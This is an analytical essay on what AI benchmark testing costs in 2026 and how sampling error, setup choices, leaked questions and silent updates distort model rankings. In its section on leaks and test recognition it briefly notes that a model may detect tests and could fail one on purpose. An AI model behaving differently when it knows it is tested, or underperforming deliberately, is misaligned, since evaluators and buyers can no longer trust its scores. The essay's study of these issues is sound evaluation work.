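Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions, and that nobody holds them accountable for those choices. This is partly too strong for companies that have signed the code. They have to justify every use of a reference model in their report and keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that the AI Office can request them. But the code is voluntary, and the public sees little of this information. Martino Lena proposes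 a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies make them.

Companies can end up following a written rule out of habit if they reuse the same justification for each release and nobody questions it. One sign would be that a company readily carries over a related model's good results but finds reasons why the bad ones don't apply. If the models are similar enough to justify skipping a test when the earlier one passed, that similarity should also justify extra testing when the earlier one failed.

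The AI Office could check the rule directly by having outside experts evaluate a random sample of the models that companies had exempted. If the experts rarely found anything that the companies had missed, the exemption would be saving money at little risk. If they often did, the conditions for the exemption would be too loose, and the AI Office could see from the results which risks they were too loose for.

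## What a model test costs and what repeating it can fix

Safety evaluations by outside experts are expensive, but in most tests of AI models a computer sends the questions and often marks the answers. This suggests an objection to the comparison with hiring, which is that people may rely on a group's record because evidence about one candidate is expensive, whereas anyone can find out how good a model is by running it.

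Low prices didn't solve the problem in the hiring experiment, though, where evaluators often passed up a signal that cost 5 cents and was worth about 98 cents. Model tests also vary enormously in price, so the objection may hold for only some of them.

### What tests cost in 2026

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A 200-question multiple-choice exam uses about a million output tokens if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per question. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a million output tokens cost $40 for Fable 5.2 and a median of $10 for comparable models, so the exam would cost roughly $40 on Fable 5.2 and $10 at the median price. MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, would cost about 60 times as much.

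Running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index costs thousands of dollars per model. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a cost of $3,013 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists $8,708 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a later version of the index. For Fable 5.2, the published token counts and prices imply a cost of at least $15,000. Its 275 million output tokens would cost $11,000, and its 28 billion input tokens would cost about $4,500 even if all of them got the 98% discount for repeated text.

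Inexpensive models also cost little to test. On a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 3 cents per index task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. Token prices are therefore a poor reason to ignore an inexpensive model from a little-known lab.

Long agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost much more per task. In AA-Briefcase, models do office jobs that end in finished files. In July the benchmark cost $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At those prices, the 91 tasks in the current version would cost about $1,600 for Opus 5 and $2,000 for Fable 5.

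ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, is more expensive still. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives $26,098 as the cost of the model's best run in the standard setup, which scored 62.7%. At low reasoning effort the same model scored only 17.5%, but the run cost more, $38,166, probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit on 55 games while scoring 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize decided to cap the cost of each game.

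ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public to learn how well people play these games. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. If everyone came once, the payments totaled between $57,500 and $80,000.

In the hiring experiment, the first signal was worth about 20 times its price. The last column of this table shows how much a decision would have to improve, in dollars, for each test to be as good a bargain:

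| Test | Cost | Decision it could inform | Benefit equal to 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | $10–$40 | Which models to shortlist | $200–$800 |
| AA-Briefcase | $1,600–$2,000 | Whether to give a model long office jobs | $32,000–$40,000 |
| Full index | $3,000–$15,000 | How to rank models for general use | $60,000–$300,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | $26,000 | Whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks | $520,000 |
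| Human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 | $57,500–$80,000 | How later models compare with people | $1.2–$1.6 million |

A test is worth running whenever its benefit exceeds its cost, so the last column isn't a minimum. For the insurance company in the earlier example, a short test was worth about $4,000 and one four times as long about $7,100. Assuming the tests were equally relevant to its letters, the company should pay for the exam or for AA-Briefcase. It would be right to skip ARC-AGI-3 or a full index run on Fable 5.2, and doing so wouldn't be under-acquisition.

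None of these tests covers insurance letters, however. If the company had a model write 3,000 of them at 2,000 tokens each, the tokens would cost about $60 at the median price. Checking the letters could cost much more. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needed five minutes per letter, checking all 3,000 would cost $7,500, and checking 30 would cost $75.

Cost may also limit which models get the more expensive tests. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 38 releases from June 9 to November 20, 2026. All 38 have a score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, but only 19 have one on ARC-AGI-3, which costs more to run. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 38 releases, and 11 of those have an ARC-AGI-3 score, compared with 8 of the 19 from other developers. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that models from famous labs get the expensive test more often.

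### How testing a model differs from testing a candidate

A model can take the same exam 500 times, or 500 copies can take it at once, and no copy will remember another's attempt. A human candidate who took it that many times would get tired and remember the questions. In the hiring experiment, evaluators could see at most five signals per candidate.

Repetition reduces sampling error, the luck in which tasks a test includes and how the model answers them. But repeating a question isn't always as useful as asking a new one. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, has 66 tasks, and the index runs each one three times, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts. If it has an even chance on every task, its score has a typical error of 6.2 points after one run and 3.6 after three. If it always solves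 33 of the tasks and never solves the rest, the error is still 6.2 points after three runs, because it comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

Another difference is that one public result can serve everyone. Employers rarely see each other's interview notes, but if a thousand companies use the $3,013 run on GPT-6 Astra, it costs about $3 per company. Someone still has to pay for it. Suppose a $9,000 run would be worth $500 to each of 100 companies. It would be worth $50,000 to them together, but none of them should buy it alone. If the lab were obscure and only ten companies were considering its model, the run would be worth $5,000 in total, and even a testing firm that cared about all of them would be right to skip it. A lab's fame therefore affects how much testing is worthwhile, even when it isn't evidence of how good the model is.

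Sharing test results also spreads any errors in them. If a public score is 5 points too low, every buyer who relies on it will underrate the model, whereas a job candidate whom one employer misjudges may still be hired by another.

A shared result may also measure a different kind of work from the one a user needs. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the general index but 3 points lower on a separate index of coding agents. Most of the drop came from a test of questions about code, where the newer model more often left out key facts. A company that used GPT-6.1 Sol for coding could have switched to a worse model because the new one scored higher on the general index and newer models in the family are usually better.

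Model scores are also more detailed than the pluses and minuses in the hiring experiment. If the bar is 60, models that score 66 and 72 both pass, but the higher score is evidence that the second model is better, provided the difference is larger than the error. The current index has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points for a model that succeeds about half the time, calculated from the number of tasks in each test and the test's weight. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 points, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 59. Some of the luck cancels out because all three faced the same tasks, but that order could still be wrong.

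### A ranking that changes twice

Suppose a buyer is choosing between model a, from a family that averages 70 points, and model b, from a family that averages 55. Within each family, the standard deviation is 8 points, so the variance is 64. Model a scores 66 and model b scores 72. The buyer blends each score with its family's average, using the rule from hiring.

For a model that gets half of its tasks right, the error variance of a score from n tasks is 2,500/n. With ten tasks it is 250, so the individual weight is:

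w = 64 / (64 + 250) ≈ 0.20

The family averages dominate, so a ranks first. With 500 tasks, the error variance falls to 5, w rises to about 0.93, and b ranks first.

Now suppose the test also has setup error, meaning that it runs the model with different prompts, tools or settings from the ones the buyer will use, and this makes the score too high or too low. If the standard deviation of this error is 5 points, it adds 25 to the error variance:

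w = 64 / (64 + 5 + 25) ≈ 0.68

That is enough to put a first again, although the buyer still has 500 tasks' worth of results for each model.

| Test | Individual weight | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Ranked first | Chance that this model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 0.20 | 69.2 | 58.5 | a | 86% |
| 500 tasks | 0.93 | 66.3 | 70.8 | b | 93% |
| 500 tasks with setup error | 0.68 | 67.3 | 66.6 | a | 54% |

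The order changes where the two estimates are equal. Model a's score is 4 points below its family's average and b's is 17 above, so:

70 − 4w = 55 + 17w

w = 15/21 ≈ 0.71

The buyer would need only 98 tasks to pass this point if there were no setup error, but would need about 4,200 with it, because even an unlimited number of tasks would raise w only to 0.72. If the setup error were 5.1 points instead of 5, no number of tasks would be enough to rank b first.

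Varying the setup works much better than adding tasks. If the buyer ran 250 tasks in each of two setups whose errors were unrelated, the setup variance would halve to 12.5 and w would be about 0.79. With the same average scores, b would lead 68.3 to 66.9.

The example keeps the scores at 66 and 72 so that only the weight changes, although a real ten-task test couldn't produce either score. Like the blending rule, it assumes correct family averages and bell curves. Sampling error is largest at 50% accuracy, so using that figure slightly overstates the error. Using the models' own scores instead wouldn't change any of the three rankings.

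The most important assumption is that setup error affects each model separately. If a setup lowered every score by 5 points, including the scores used to compute the family averages, the ranking would not change.

An error of five points is plausible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning the same test can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and they cite earlier work in which using different testing software moved it by more than 5.

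### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

The difference can be far larger. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, where effort mattered much less.

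If ARC Prize ran GPT-6.2 Astra through the standard setup a thousand times, it would get a very precise score, but that score would still be about 70%, compared with about 100% in the adapted setup. Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapted one to see how a model does with the features its developer built for it. For a company that will use those features on similar tasks, the standard score is about 30 points too low.

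The choice of setup also affects how much progress a lab seems to have made. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the adapted score, already at 99.9%, had almost no room to rise. People also compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those scores came from different setups. In the standard setup, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

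In July 2026 a change of setup reversed a ranking on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Claude Opus 5 had officially scored 30.2%, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported much better results for Sol when its reasoning was retained and its context compressed, which put it ahead of Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

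If a setup does suit one company's models better, the family average won't correct the error. A setup that discards reasoning OpenAI's models depend on will lower all their scores, and so OpenAI's average. The blending rule would then pull a new OpenAI model's score towards an average that is also too low.

A model's score sometimes includes answers from a related model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some test questions that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted those answers, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. The first result applies to buyers whose software switches to Opus after a refusal, and the second to buyers who will have only Fable.

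Smaller choices can also decide which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that changing only the effort setting moved Claude Fable 5.1 from 58 to 66 on the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at about the same time. Artificial Analysis also reported that the two models tied at 53 after the index's tests were revised, although neither model had changed.

### Leaks, updates and models that recognise a test

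Repeating a test can't correct for questions the model has already seen. Models can memorise test items that appear in their training data (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). If a model would get 60% on new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score about 68% each time the test is run.

Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate of ability even if each one has problems. This works for errors that differ from test to test, such as wrong answer keys, but less well for leaked test questions, which nearly always raise scores. Models from one lab may also share training data, in which case the same leaks would inflate the family average.

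Keeping questions secret is a better defence. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of its index, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on sets that aren't public. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and the evaluator still has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private set, not because of money or the model's expected ability.

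An old score can also belong to a model that people can no longer use. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 that scored 75.7% on an earlier set of puzzles. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was a different version from the one tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Readers who knew this could allow for the change. If a developer silently updates the model behind a product name, buyers may keep relying on the old score.

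Small updates can change a model's score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, and the version with "1017" added to its name scored 78.1% in October. Running 500 tasks on one day wouldn't reveal the effect of a later update, but running 50 every month might, if the change was large.

If a model can detect a test, repeating the test only measures more precisely how the model behaves when it detects one. GPT-6.2 Astra may be such a model, judging by the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. This is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, because a model can't pretend to solve a puzzle, although it could fail one on purpose.

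### When a buyer can stop relying on the family

The cheaper a test is, the more likely it is that skipping it is a mistake. The costs above can be combined with the ranking example to show how much a buyer would have to spend before the family average stopped mattering much:

| Type of task | Cost per task | 10 tasks (w = 0.20) | 98 tasks (w = 0.71) | 500 tasks (w = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
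| Multiple-choice question | $0.05–$0.20 | $0.50–$2 | $5–$20 | $25–$100 |
| AA-Briefcase job | $18–$22 | $180–$220 | $1,700–$2,200 | $8,900–$11,200 |
| ARC-AGI-3 game | $340–$475 | $3,400–$4,700 | $34,000–$46,500 | $171,000–$237,000 |

These figures leave out setup error and use the example's spread of 8 points within each family. The last row probably overstates the cost, because each game has several levels and so provides more evidence than a single pass or fail.

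If the test uses short questions that a computer can mark, a buyer can reduce the family's share of the estimate to 7% by spending $100 or less. For that kind of work, the buyer has little reason to judge a model by its family, as long as the questions are new to the model and resemble the job.

A small company that can afford only ten long agent jobs should still give the family average about 80% of the weight in this example, unless it can find a public result from a similar setup. Few buyers would pay for 500 such jobs, and hardly any would pay for ARC-AGI-3 or a study with hundreds of people. Most will have to rely on published results for these tests, or on the family average where there are none.

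Once a test has about 100 tasks, its sampling error is about as large as the 5-point setup error in the example. Beyond that size, a buyer usually gains more from testing in the setup it will use than from adding tasks. If testing in that setup removed the setup error completely, 98 tasks would be enough to rank b first.
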